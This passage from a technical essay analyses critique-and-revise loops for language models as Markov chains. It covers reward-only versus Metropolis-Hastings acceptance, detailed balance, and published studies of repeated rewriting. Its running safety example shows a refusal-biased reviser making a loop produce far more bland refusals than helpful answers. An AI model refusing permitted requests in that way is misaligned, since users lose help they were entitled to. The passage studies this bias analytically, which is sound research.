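| A, harmful | 60% | 27% | 10% | 3% |
| B, bland refusal | 10% | 18% | 70% | 76% |
| C, safe and helpful | 30% | 55% | 20% | 22% |

The loop replaces most of the harmful answers, largely with refusals. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.57, compared with 0.33 for the unrevised base distribution. The objective J gives the same ranking, with values of −0.03 for the loop, 0.55 for the base distribution and 0.79 for the target. The loop has the highest average reward of the three, but its refusals take it so far from p that the penalty exceeds the reward.

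The full Metropolis-Hastings ratio prevents this. For a move from A to B, the ratio is the product of 4 from the reward, 1/6 from the base probabilities and 1/7 from the Hastings correction, so the exact rule accepts the move with probability 2/21. It accepts moves from C to B at the same rate and accepts every other proposal. However, it reduces harmful responses more slowly. Starting from p, the exact chain gives 48% harmful responses after one round and 31% after five, while the reward-only loop gives 7% after one.

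### Revisers for which the rule is exact

Reward-only acceptance samples the intended target when K is reversible with respect to p, because μ then equals p. The simplest such reviser redraws from the base model, as in the first chain for the running example. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, prove this case for image generators, where the state of the chain is the random noise from which the generator makes a picture. They would not rely on this chain alone, because for a fixed number of draws it is worse at finding high rewards than keeping the best draw. Once the current sample is good, the chain rejects almost every proposal, since each is drawn independently of that sample. Their method uses a few fresh draws for large jumps and a different procedure for small improvements.

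A reviser can also keep much of the draft and still be reversible with respect to p. Phunyaphibarn and Sung (2026), in *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain*, built one for molecules and DNA sequences. They use a discrete diffusion model, which learns to restore sequences whose symbols have been masked or replaced at random. Each round damages the current sequence x by a random amount, giving y, and the model restores y to a new sequence x'. If m(y) is the overall probability of the damaged sequence, then

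p(x) K(x'|x) = Σ m(y) p(x|y) p(x'|y), summed over every y.

The right-hand side is symmetric in x and x', so only the reward difference remains in the acceptance ratio. The derivation assumes that the model's restoration process matches the damage process at every noise level. Phunyaphibarn and Sung consider this assumption mild because the model is trained to satisfy it. Their sampler reached higher rewards than the competing methods on all four reward functions they tried.

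The same algebra applies to the exact Gibbs sampler, with the critique in place of the damaged sequence. But unlike a damaged sequence, a critique contains an instruction to improve the draft.

Statisticians face the same trade-off with Gaussian priors. A standard method, the preconditioned Crank-Nicolson proposal, shrinks the current point slightly towards the prior's mean and adds just enough noise to leave the prior unchanged, so the acceptance test needs only the change in likelihood. Adding a drift towards more probable regions can improve the proposal, but *Mesh Invariant Infinite Dimensional Adaptive MCMC for Latent Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that the steered proposal is no longer reversible with respect to the prior and needs a more complicated correction. Instructions to remove faults also steer a reviser's proposals.

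### Revisers that go round in circles

The theorem requires detailed balance. Suppose instead that the reviser always turns A into B, B into C and C into A, as in the three-state rotation described earlier. Its own distribution is uniform, so tilting it would give A, B and C weights in the ratio 1:4:4.

Under reward-only acceptance, the loop accepts every move from A to B and from B to C, but only a quarter of those from C to A. It therefore stays at A for one round, at B for one round and at C for four rounds on average, so its stationary distribution is (1, 1, 4)/6. B and C have equal rewards and equal probability under μ, yet C comes up four times as often because its next revision would be A, a harmful answer that the rule usually rejects.

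If the cycle runs the other way, from A to C to B to A, the stationary distribution is (1, 4, 1)/6. The reviser's own distribution is still uniform and the rewards are the same, but the probabilities of B and C are swapped. So no formula that uses only μ and the rewards can give the stationary distribution of every loop. In general, finding it requires knowing K and solving the stationarity equations, which is easy for three responses but infeasible for text.

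Irreversibility can also cause only small errors in the prediction. The reviser used earlier to illustrate incompatible conditionals, which saw only the critique, is not reversible. Tilting its own distribution predicts 5% A, 23% B and 72% C, while the actual loop ends at 5%, 18% and 77%. The prediction is exact for A because B and C are equally likely to turn into A. If we track only whether a response is harmful, which separates A from B and C, the loop is therefore a chain with two states. Any such chain with a stationary distribution satisfies detailed balance, because crossings between the two states must alternate in direction.

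That makes the theorem useful for yes-or-no properties. Without an acceptance step, the reviser that fixes 10% of wrong solutions per round and spoils 5% of right ones settles at odds of two to one in favour of correct solutions. If correct solutions have a reward log 4 higher than wrong ones and β = 1, reward-only acceptance multiplies these odds by four, to eight to one, so 8/9 of solutions are correct. The calculation does not use the base model's accuracy.

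For more than two states, Kolmogorov's criterion tests reversibility without requiring μ. The product of the transition probabilities along every closed route must equal the product along the same route in reverse. For the reviser that favors refusals, A to B to C to A gives 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.007, and the reverse gives 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.007. For the cycle, the products are 1 and 0. Measurements are needed to determine which case a language model is closer to.

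### Three systems that omit the factor

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) are unusually explicit in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* about what the rule leaves out. Their method, DEO, trains one language model, the solver, on mathematics problems that another writes. Earlier systems such as R-Zero also train the problem-writer, or challenger, to produce problems that are difficult for the solver. DEO keeps the writer's weights fixed and searches for suitable problems with a Markov chain. The chain's states are problems, and its target is the writer's own distribution π₀ tilted by a difficulty score.

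Each training round begins with 2,000 problems. The writer revises each one up to five times, using one of five operations, such as adding a second condition or asking for an input given the output. The solver attempts every new problem nine times. The score is highest when the most common answer accounts for about half the attempts, and a penalty discourages near-duplicates. With β = 0.1, a revision that moves the most common answer's count one attempt further from half has about an 11% chance of acceptance if the penalty doesn't change. The solver then trains on the surviving problems, with its own majority answers as labels.

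Deng and colleagues write out the omitted factor,

π₀(x') K(x|x') / ( π₀(x) K(x'|x) ),

and state that it cancels only if the revisions are reversible with respect to π₀. The operations can be undone, but this doesn't make the reverse revision equally likely. They add that a symmetric kernel would not be enough either. The theorem explains why: a kernel with K(x'|x) = K(x|x') has a uniform μ, so the loop would weight problems by difficulty alone and π₀ would drop out.

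Their theoretical guarantee concerns an idealised DEO that samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Under further conditions, it bounds the solver's worst-case uncertainty over all problem distributions within a certain KL divergence of π₀. They call exact sampling an idealisation and do not claim that more rounds would achieve it. They are right to be cautious, because more rounds bring a reward-only loop closer to its own stationary distribution, which need not be the tilted one. If the revisions favour elaborate problems, the solver prepares for a worst case around those problems instead of around π₀.

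The practical results are still good. The table gives average accuracy on seven math benchmarks after three training rounds. "No walk" trains on the writer's first problems without revising them.

| Solver | Before training | No walk | R-Zero | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.4% | 27.5% | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 53.6% |

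DEO also took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero. Its advantage over the version without the walk is less certain. For Qwen3-4B, the version without the walk was slightly ahead after the first and second rounds, but its average fell by two points in the third. The walk also uses extra computation, and the comparison removes the revisions together with the acceptance step, so it cannot isolate the effect of acceptance. The walk did raise the share of Qwen3-4B's problems within the target difficulty range from 51% to 69%, though Deng and colleagues measured this with the same solver attempts that had guided the selection.

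The VPP-MH method of Zhang and colleagues, which revises plain-English hypotheses about a data set, has a separate acceptance test. It keeps ten hypotheses and revises each one 20 times. At each step, a language model receives the current hypothesis's predictions on ten examples and the correct labels, then proposes a better hypothesis. In classification tasks, each correct prediction multiplies the likelihood by 0.95 and each wrong one by 0.05. A revision that makes one more error than the current hypothesis is therefore 19 times less likely to be accepted than one that makes the same number, so the rule rarely lets a hypothesis get worse on the current examples.

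Of the two factors this rule omits, the proposal ratio matters more here because the reviser has already seen the labels. Its own distribution favours hypotheses that fit the data, and the acceptance step favours them again. If μ were proportional to the prior times the likelihood, the loop would sample from the prior times the likelihood squared, which is more confident than the evidence warrants.

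The comparison with unconditional acceptance covered three tasks and three random seeds. On the digit-sum task, accuracy was 97.2% with the acceptance step and 75.0% without it. The acceptance step also lowered the mean squared error on a linear regression task from 2.09 to 0.88. Both versions were nearly perfect at separating points inside a circle from points outside it. The size of the digit-sum gain is uncertain because the same method with ten hypotheses scored 90.6% in the main experiment but 75.6% in a test of different numbers of hypotheses, which is about the same as unconditional acceptance.

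*SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) goes furthest in defending the omission. Its system keeps a population of programs, copies the better ones, has language models revise each copy, and accepts or rejects the revisions based only on reward. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu prove detailed balance for the full acceptance ratio, but then set the missing factor to one because commercial models do not reveal the probabilities needed to compute it. They argue that most revisions change only a few lines, so the two programs' base probabilities should be nearly equal, as should the two proposal probabilities, and that the high acceptance rates they observe support this.

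Neither small edits nor a high acceptance rate shows that the reward-only loop samples accurately. For a reversible reviser, the factor omitted for each edit is the factor by which that edit changes p(x)/μ(x), and these factors multiply along a series of edits. If each edit raises μ/p by only 10%, fifty edits in the same direction raise it about 117-fold. In the running example with the reviser biased toward refusals, the reward-only loop accepts 93% of proposals once it has settled, while the exact rule accepts 65%. The reward-only rate is high because a steered reviser mostly proposes responses with good rewards, and the rule checks nothing else.

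### A filter that need not be a sampler

All three groups can reply that they wanted better problems, hypotheses or programs, and got them. Zhang and colleagues say that beating unconditional acceptance is "the property we actually need for robustness". A single bad revision can overwrite a good hypothesis, and a filter makes this unlikely whether or not detailed balance holds. SMCEvolve got the best score among four systems on nine of ten mathematical construction tasks. Someone who wants a dense packing of circles can check the winning program's output directly and doesn't need to know how often the loop would have produced it.

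The theorem supports this defence when the reviser is reversible. Multiplying μ by an increasing function of the reward cannot lower the average reward, so in the long run a reward-only filter gives an average reward at least as high as accepting everything. In the running example, it raises the share of safe responses from 90% to 97%. The filtered loop's long-run distribution also maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from μ, which replaces the base model as the reference distribution.

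Without reversibility, reward-only acceptance can lower the average reward. Suppose a reviser always turns a decent text into a rough one and a rough text into an excellent one. It turns an excellent text back into a decent one a tenth of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Let the rewards be 0 for decent, −log 20 for rough and log 2 for excellent, with β = 1. If the loop accepts everything, 83% of its responses are excellent in the long run. With reward-only acceptance, it rejects 19 out of 20 revisions from decent to rough, and the excellent share drops to 49%. The average reward falls from 0.33 to 0.27.

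How much the missing factor matters in practice depends on how interchangeable responses with equal rewards are. Among such responses, a reward-only loop with a reversible reviser keeps the reviser's proportions, whereas the target keeps the base model's. For hypotheses this may be harmless. In one run of a related method that Zhang and colleagues tested on the digit-sum task, the surviving hypotheses were four wordings of the same correct rule, and it makes no difference which of them is most common. But a refusal and a helpful answer can have the same safety score without being interchangeable, and making the filter stricter doesn't restore the balance between them. At β = 1/2, the loop with the reviser biased toward refusals gives a harmful answer only 0.7% of the time, but it still refuses three and a half times as often as it helps.

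## What repeated rewriting by language models does on its own

The long-run output of a reward-only loop depends on the reviser's distribution μ and on whether its revision kernel is reversible. Neither involves the reward, so one can measure both by having a model repeatedly rewrite its own output and accepting every version.

Song, Cao and colleagues applied Kolmogorov's criterion to chains of this kind in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025). In their first task, the model sees a word whose letters add up to 100 (A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on), such as WIZARDS, and has to answer with another, such as BUZZY. Three models made 20,000 attempts each. For each model, the researchers estimated K(x'|x) as the fraction of times it answered x' when the prompt was x.

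Two of the models produced few different valid words, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude kept returning to ATTITUDE, and from there it found another valid word in only 62 of 3,542 attempts. If the loop keeps the current word whenever an attempt fails, these counts give ATTITUDE about 98% of the probability under μ. Detailed balance also holds automatically, because in the long run every move between words starts or ends at ATTITUDE, which leaves no round trip through three words that could be more likely in one direction than the other.

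GPT-5 Nano was more varied, with 645 valid words. Repeated rewriting can lead from any one of 630 of these words to any other, so μ is unique and the criterion can be applied.

### The closed-loop test

Kolmogorov's criterion can be tested on any three words for which the model made all six possible moves between them. The test compares the product of the move probabilities around the loop in one direction with the product in the other. Each probability is estimated as the number of times the model made that move divided by the number of attempts from the starting word. The attempts are the same in both products and cancel, so the test only needs to compare the product of three move counts with the product of the other three. Song and colleagues found 140 such triplets for GPT-5 Nano, and the two products agreed within sampling error.

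They repeated the test on an agent that searches for a formula to fit a data set. The agent uses several language models, and its prompts contain an earlier formula and feedback on how well formulas fit. The test covered 50,228 moves between 7,484 formulas. The 620 closed loops were again consistent with detailed balance.

A second test uses pairs. Under detailed balance,

log( K(x'|x) / K(x|x') ) = log μ(x') − log μ(x),

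so a single number per formula has to explain the ratios for all its pairs. Song and colleagues fitted these numbers, which they call potentials (a low potential means a high μ), and compared the predicted log ratios with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.92.

Fitting thousands of numbers to sparse data can produce some correlation by itself. The researchers therefore applied the same procedure to data with randomly redrawn destinations, which gave a floor for the correlation, and to data simulated from a kernel that obeys detailed balance, which gave a ceiling. They also built chains whose states are strings of random integers, which mean nothing to the model.

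| Task | Two-way pairs | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters adding to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words with S, Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The meaningful tasks are closer to their ceilings, and the random strings are closer to their floors. The method therefore does not automatically produce reversibility. The formula agent comes fairly close to it, but the five-letter words are a much weaker case.

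### What the test can miss

The correlations use only pairs with moves in both directions. For the formula agent, 18,935 pairs had moves in one direction only, about 14 times the number with moves in both. For GPT-5 Nano's words there were 8,805 one-way pairs, about 27 times the number with moves in both. Most of these moves occurred once, so the reverse move could be either rare or impossible. Song and colleagues checked that the one-way pairs are broadly compatible with the fitted potentials, but a single observation can't rule out much. The comparison also leaves out pairs whose potentials imply that one direction is more than about 50,000 times as likely as the other. This exclusion is reasonable because no sample of this size could measure such a ratio. But a reviser told to remove harmful content will make many moves that it almost never reverses, and the test provides the least evidence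 about those.

Sampling error can also hide large violations. The critique-only reviser from the running example, which is not reversible, shows how large. Averaged over the critic's comments, its probabilities are:

| Draft | Revision A | Revision B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| B, bland refusal | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| C, safe and helpful | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

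Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.46 × 0.67 × 0.19 ≈ 0.059. The opposite direction gives 0.43 × 0.14 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011, which is smaller by a factor of about five. If each of the six moves occurs only twice, the minimum for the formula agent's triplets, the sampling error of the ratio is also roughly a factor of five or six. Detecting this violation of reversibility at two standard errors takes about nine observations of each move. However, tilting μ predicted this reviser's loop to within about five percentage points, so approximate reversibility may be good enough for a rough forecast.

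The design of the word tasks may also favour reversibility. When a prompt asks for "another" word with the same property, the old and new words have the same role. A model that drew each new word from a fixed distribution, regardless of the old word, would satisfy detailed balance exactly, with that distribution as its μ. An instruction to repair a fault does not have this symmetry. The formula agent is closer to critique and revision, since its prompts ask for good formulas and report on earlier ones, but formulas are short strings that recur often enough to count.

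Even a perfect result would only show that the reviser has a consistent preference. One formula in the study has a potential of −3.30 and another has 5.70, so μ gives the first about 8,000 times the probability of the second. Song and colleagues state that the models tend to move towards low-potential formulas, which do not necessarily fit the data better. A reward-only loop would start from this preference and adjust it according to the reward.

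μ has a clear meaning in one kind of chain. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning, in which a learner infers a hypothesis from data, generates new data from that hypothesis, and repeats. If both steps sample from conditionals of the same joint distribution, the chain is a Gibbs sampler, and the distribution of hypotheses converges to the learner's prior, which is its distribution over hypotheses before it sees any data. μ does not have this interpretation when the critic and reviser are incompatible.

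### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two wordings of a sentence. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" became "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection" and then changed back.

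Wang and colleagues' periodicity score is one minus the average length-normalized edit distance between texts two rounds apart. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. For comparison, a direct paraphrase of a paragraph differed from its source by 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. A high score alone doesn't prove that there is a cycle, because a text that had stopped changing would also score highly. But they also compared every pair of rounds and found that texts from even rounds resembled each other, as did those from odd rounds.

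The cycle persisted under random switching between four prompts, and also between four models. The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing is invertible, meaning that the source of a paraphrase is itself a good paraphrase of the result. Polishing, clarification and translation back and forth gave scores between 0.83 and 0.87. However, the experiments favour repetition because the program generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

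Suppose a reviser always turns text X into Y and Y into X. This two-step cycle satisfies detailed balance, because under the stationary distribution, which gives each text probability 1/2, moves from X to Y are as frequent as moves from Y to X. But the cycle is periodic. A chain that starts at X is at X after every even number of rounds, so it never converges to the stationary distribution.

Occasional rejection solves this. If Y has four times the likelihood of X, a reward-only loop accepts every move from X to Y and only a quarter of the moves back. The probabilities of X and Y approach 1/5 and 4/5, as the tilting formula predicts, and each round shrinks the gap between the current probabilities and these limits to a quarter of its previous size. But if the two texts have equal rewards, the loop accepts every move and alternates between them forever. A developer can prevent this by rejecting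 one revision in ten at random, which leaves the stationary distribution unchanged and shrinks the gap by a fifth each round.

When Wang and colleagues also put the previous paraphrase in the prompt and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle grew to three steps. A fixed rotation of three texts violates detailed balance, which the tilting formula requires. Trying to prevent repetition by showing a reviser its earlier attempts can therefore make the formula inapplicable.

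### Forward and backward perplexity

Wang and colleagues also measured how predictable each step was in both directions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text, per token (a word or piece of a word). If a text of n tokens has perplexity S, the model gives it probability S⁻ⁿ. The forward perplexity of a revision x' given its draft x thus provides an estimate of K(x'|x), and the backward perplexity of the draft given its revision provides an estimate of K(x|x'). The Hastings correction is the ratio of the second probability to the first, K(x|x')/K(x'|x).

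The forward perplexity quickly fell to a low level. The backward perplexity started high and fell over the following rounds until it was close to the forward one. Small differences between the two matter because they compound over the tokens. Suppose the draft and revision are both 30 tokens long, with a forward perplexity of 1.2 and a backward perplexity of 1.5. The Hastings correction is (1.2/1.5)³⁰, or about 1/800. It would be 1 if the two perplexities were equal.

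So the factor that reward-only acceptance omits can be very far from 1 in the first rounds, when the text changes most, and much closer to 1 once the chain has reached its cycle. A factor far from 1 does not by itself show that the reviser is irreversible, because under detailed balance the factor equals μ(x)/μ(x'), which is small whenever a revision replaces a text that the reviser would rarely write with one that it often writes. Wang and colleagues started from human sentences, which the reviser would likely write only rarely. A draft from the model itself may be easier to recover from its revision.

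The full acceptance ratio also contains p(x')/p(x), so a paraphrase that is more probable than the original under the base model recovers some of the lost acceptance probability. Perplexities under the paraphrasing prompt can't show how much. They also describe ordinary sampling, but Wang and colleagues kept the best of ten candidates, so the perplexities only approximate the kernel of their chain.

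### How much of the draft survives

Repeated polishing does not behave like the chains described so far, which reach the same distribution μ from any draft. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve the content. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a round that changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average, but 8% of the abstracts changed again in the last round.

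At the default temperature, the edits shrank by about 60% per round towards a floor of 0.7%, and 44% of the abstracts were still changing in round ten. The fitted edits add up to less than a fifth of the text, so each abstract stayed close to its original. An outside judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the tenth version over both the original and the first revision for all ten temperature-0 abstracts it compared.

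That is what an author wants from an editor, but it makes the chain reducible. The chain can settle on many different texts, and the starting draft determines which one it reaches. An acceptance step cannot change this, because it can only choose among revisions that the reviser proposes. In the running example, suppose the reviser turns A into B and leaves B and C unchanged. Starting from the base distribution, the loop ends with 70% refusals and 30% helpful answers. Raising the reward of C makes no difference, because the reviser never proposes C for any other draft.

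More randomness lets a chain reach more sentences, but the chain takes much longer to settle. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase single sentences for 500 rounds with ordinary sampling, the chains averaged 104 to 163 distinct sentences, depending on the source of the text. In the last 50 rounds, at least two thirds of the chains still produced sentences that had not appeared earlier in the chain.

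They then tried to estimate the stationary distribution μ directly. For each chain they kept the roughly ten sentences that recurred most, grouped the rest together, and estimated the transition probabilities from the first 250 of the 500 rounds. The resulting distribution differed from the frequencies in the last 250 rounds by 0.31 to 0.41 in total variation distance. Reusing the frequencies from the first 250 rounds did better, at 0.25 to 0.33. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chains had not reached a stationary regime. If 500 rounds are too few to estimate μ for one sentence, counting exact repeats will not work for full-length answers, because whole paragraphs rarely recurred within 50 rounds.

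Coarser properties of a text are easier to track than its exact wording. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a paper on repeated rewriting of programs, reviews a study by Perez and colleagues in which models passed texts along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Toxicity, positivity and reading difficulty all moved towards equilibrium values, so the exact wording can keep changing long after the properties a developer cares about have settled.

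This may also explain an apparent conflict between studies. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared successive texts by meaning, using numerical representations of whole sentences, and found that repeated paraphrasing converged to a stable region without alternating. Two wordings of the same sentence lie close together on such a measure, so a chain that cycled between them would appear stable. When the same model was instructed to negate the text each time, the chain reached no stable region. Whether the chain settled depended on the instruction, so results for paraphrasing may not carry over to critique. Tacheny's framework includes loops that generate, criticise and revise, but the experiments tested only single instructions.

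### Revision in response to criticism

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) studies something closer to a critique-and-revise loop. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. The study is small, with 144 sequences in total. When the models saw only their own text, the average edit fell from 19% of the text in the first two rounds to 9% in rounds six and seven, without a systematic gain in accuracy. The drop was 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. One outside check of the answer after a few rounds, such as a single calculation, made the edits larger again. New information changes the revision kernel, so a chain that had nearly stopped changing under the old kernel could start changing again.

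In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the unreliable critic with a program that checked each draft against exact requirements, such as a word count or a list of forbidden words, and reported every violation. Nineteen models attempted 480 cases of each of three types, with up to eight revisions per case. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

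Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft exactly. About half to 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row, while only 8% to 14% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts. At least among failures, criticism thus seems to produce fixed points more often than the alternation typical of paraphrase. A model can settle on a text that still violates the requirements even when the prompt accurately lists the text's faults.

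The reviser mattered much more than the draft. When revising the same GLM-4 9B drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met an exact word count and kept the required phrases in 85.4% of cases, while GLM did so in 8.3%. This fits the view that a loop's revision kernel determines its output.

The next revision can also depend on earlier drafts and feedback that remain in the context. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat themselves and deleted this history, but kept the current draft and its feedback. The chance that the next revision escaped the repetition rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM, although the final success rate rose by only 11 and 5 points. On other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made escape less likely. A loop that keeps its history in context is therefore not a Markov chain on drafts, and a kernel K(x'|x) estimated with one history may be wrong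 for another.

Neither DeVilling nor Jiang and colleagues tested reversibility. Jiang's runs could not have tested it because they stopped at the first success, so they never recorded how often a reviser spoils a satisfactory draft. For harmful prompts, a developer could measure this by giving the reviser many harmful, refusing and helpful drafts and counting how often each kind of draft becomes each kind of revision. Three categories are the fewest that allow a closed loop, and with so few, every move can occur often enough to count. Counting by category would miss any cycles among texts within a category, and a category may predict the next revision less well than the text itself does. The counts would still show whether the reviser turns helpful answers into refusals more often than refusals into helpful answers.

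## Scores that cannot serve as likelihoods: binary, negative and noisy rewards

The likelihood of a draft x is L(x) = exp(r(x)/β). Under reward-only acceptance, a revision x' of x is accepted with probability min(1, L(x')/L(x)), and a loop with a reversible reviser samples in proportion to μ(x)L(x). For this to be a probability distribution, L can't be negative. L must also be positive at the starting draft, because otherwise the first ratio divides by zero.

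The exponential of a finite reward is always positive, so it meets both conditions. But Gallego skips the exponential in all three experiments and sets the likelihood equal to a score computed from a classifier's output. Only the score for film reviews, a rating from 1 to 5, is a valid likelihood for every draft. The score for harmful prompts is 0 or 1, and the score for news stories is minus the count of personal names.

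### Pass or fail

With L = 1 for safe responses and L = 0 for unsafe ones, the target is the base distribution conditioned on passing. In the running example A disappears, and B and C keep their one-to-three ratio, so the target is 25% B and 75% C. The strength β has no effect, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. (If 0 and 1 were the rewards instead, with β = 1, the likelihoods would be 1 and e ≈ 2.72, and the target would still be 36% harmful.)

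A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish between passing responses, so the loop produces them in the same proportions as the reviser does. With the reviser that favours refusals, the loop settles at 78% B and 22% C, almost the reverse of the target.

Until the loop finds a passing response, the ratio's denominator is zero. If the revision passes, 1/0 can be read as infinity and the revision accepted. If both fail, the ratio is 0/0, which has no value. Medina-Aguayo, Lee and Roberts (2015), in *Stability of Noisy Metropolis-Hastings*, restrict one of their samplers to strictly positive weights for this reason. Double failures must have been common in Gallego's experiment. On the test prompts, 84% of the 7B model's drafts and 28% of its responses after self-critique were unsafe. If the training prompts were similar, draft and revision both failed on 12% to 28% of the 478 prompts, or roughly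 57 to 134 of them. Gallego does not specify what happens to these pairs. Keeping either text would put harmful answers into the training data, while dropping the pair would remove the prompts that are hardest for the model to answer safely.

A developer has three options when both texts fail:

- **Stay.** The loop keeps the draft until a revision passes. This works if the reviser can repair a draft in one step. If it first turns detailed instructions for a fraud into vague ones and only then into a refusal, the loop never gets past the detailed version.
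- **Move.** The loop accepts the failing revision. It can then reach the refusal in two rounds, but the score gives no guidance along the way, so the loop may also wander among failing texts for a long time.
- **Restart.** The loop discards the draft and draws a new one from the base model.

Generating new drafts until one passes, before any revision, is called rejection sampling. It samples exactly from the target distribution and takes 2.5 drafts on average in the running example. With a pass rate of 16% on every prompt, it would take about six. Revising the accepted draft moves the distribution away from the target. One round with the reviser that favours refusals raises the share of B from 25% to 49%, and further rounds take it towards 78%.

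Another way to avoid the zero is to start from a text that is certain to pass. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) does this for outputs that must follow a formal grammar. Its chain starts from the output of a decoder that blocks every continuation the grammar forbids. No such decoder exists for a safety classifier, but a developer could start from a stock refusal. In the running example, a loop that starts at B with the same reviser produces C 10% of the time after one round and never more than 22% of the time in any later round.

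### Passing responses that cannot reach each other

A zero likelihood can also prevent the chain from moving between drafts that pass. This happens with a different reviser that can get from a refusal to a helpful answer only through a harmful draft. From A, it writes B or C with probability 45% each and otherwise leaves A unchanged. From B or C, it proposes A 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The pass-or-fail rule rejects every move to A, so the loop can never move between B and C. The loop ends with 40% refusals and 60% helpful answers if it starts from the base distribution, but 50% of each if every run starts at A.

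The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small positive number ε. Zhang and colleagues' likelihood for hypotheses avoids zeros this way. With ε = 0.01, the target in the running example contains 1.5% harmful responses. The chain can now cross from B to C, but it accepts only one in a hundred proposals to move from B to A, and only half of those visits to A lead on to C. The crossing takes about 2,000 rounds on average. With ε = 1/4 it takes about 80 rounds, but the likelihoods have the same one-to-four ratio as in the original example, so the target is 27% harmful again.

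A developer can keep the faster crossing and avoid the harmful answers by running the smoothed chain and discarding any run whose final response fails. All passing responses have the same likelihood, so smoothing does not change their relative proportions, and the remaining responses follow the distribution defined by the unsmoothed score. For an exact sampler with ε = 1/4, this discards 27% of the runs.

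### A count with a minus sign

For the news stories, Gallego defines exp(r(x)) as minus the number of personal names in the story. An exponential is always positive, so no reward r satisfies this definition. The acceptance rule can still be computed because the minus signs cancel in the ratio. If the draft contains n names and the revision n', the rule accepts the revision with probability min(1, n'/n).

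This is the opposite of what the experiment needs. The rule always accepts a revision that raises the number of names from four to five. It accepts a drop from four to one only a quarter of the time, and never accepts a drop from four to zero. With a reversible reviser, it would sample stories in proportion to μ(x) times the number of names.

Gallego writes that the rule always accepts a revision with fewer names, and the results suggest that the experiment used a rule of that kind. Under the literal formula, a draft with four names and a revision with one would leave 3.25 names on average, whereas keeping every revision would leave one. The literal formula can never leave fewer names on average than accepting every revision. Yet the model trained with the acceptance step produced 0.35 names per story, compared with 0.50 for the model trained without it.

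Putting the minus sign inside the exponential gives the behaviour that Gallego describes. With L = exp(−n), the loop accepts every revision that removes names and accepts one that adds a single name 37% of the time. L = 1/(1 + n) also fits the description, since the loop still accepts every reduction, but it gives a story without names only five times the weight of a story with four, whereas exp(−n) gives it 55 times the weight. Working out a rule's target therefore requires knowing how often it accepts changes for the worse, as well as knowing that it accepts all improvements.

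### Ratings from 1 to 5

The sentiment rating is a valid likelihood because it is always positive, but it is a weak one. It can change the odds between any two reviews by at most a factor of 5, the ratio of a five-star rating to a one-star rating. If the base model writes one five-star review for every 99 one-star reviews, the target contains 4.8% five-star reviews.

This limit lets us compare Gallego's result with the target. The median rating after training was 5, so at least half of the reviews had the top rating. The target would contain that many only if the original model wrote five-star reviews at least a sixth of the time, even though the prompts asked for negative reviews and its median rating was 1. Self-critique without a reward also reached a median of 5, so the reviser alone can account for the improvement, without the likelihood.

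A developer who wants a stronger preference can lower β, which raises the largest factor to 25 at β = 1/2. The developer can also use the rating as the reward, so that the likelihoods run from e to e⁵ and the largest factor is about 55. The classifier's output gives no reason to prefer either choice, because a rating scale only puts reviews in order. Using the rating as a likelihood assumes that going from one star to two doubles a review's weight, while going from four to five increases it by a quarter. Relabelling the categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would keep the order but change the target distribution.

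### Accepting only improvements

Many refinement loops don't use likelihoods and accept a revision only if it scores higher. This greedy rule just requires that scores can be ordered, so it works with negative numbers, ratings and a first draft that fails.

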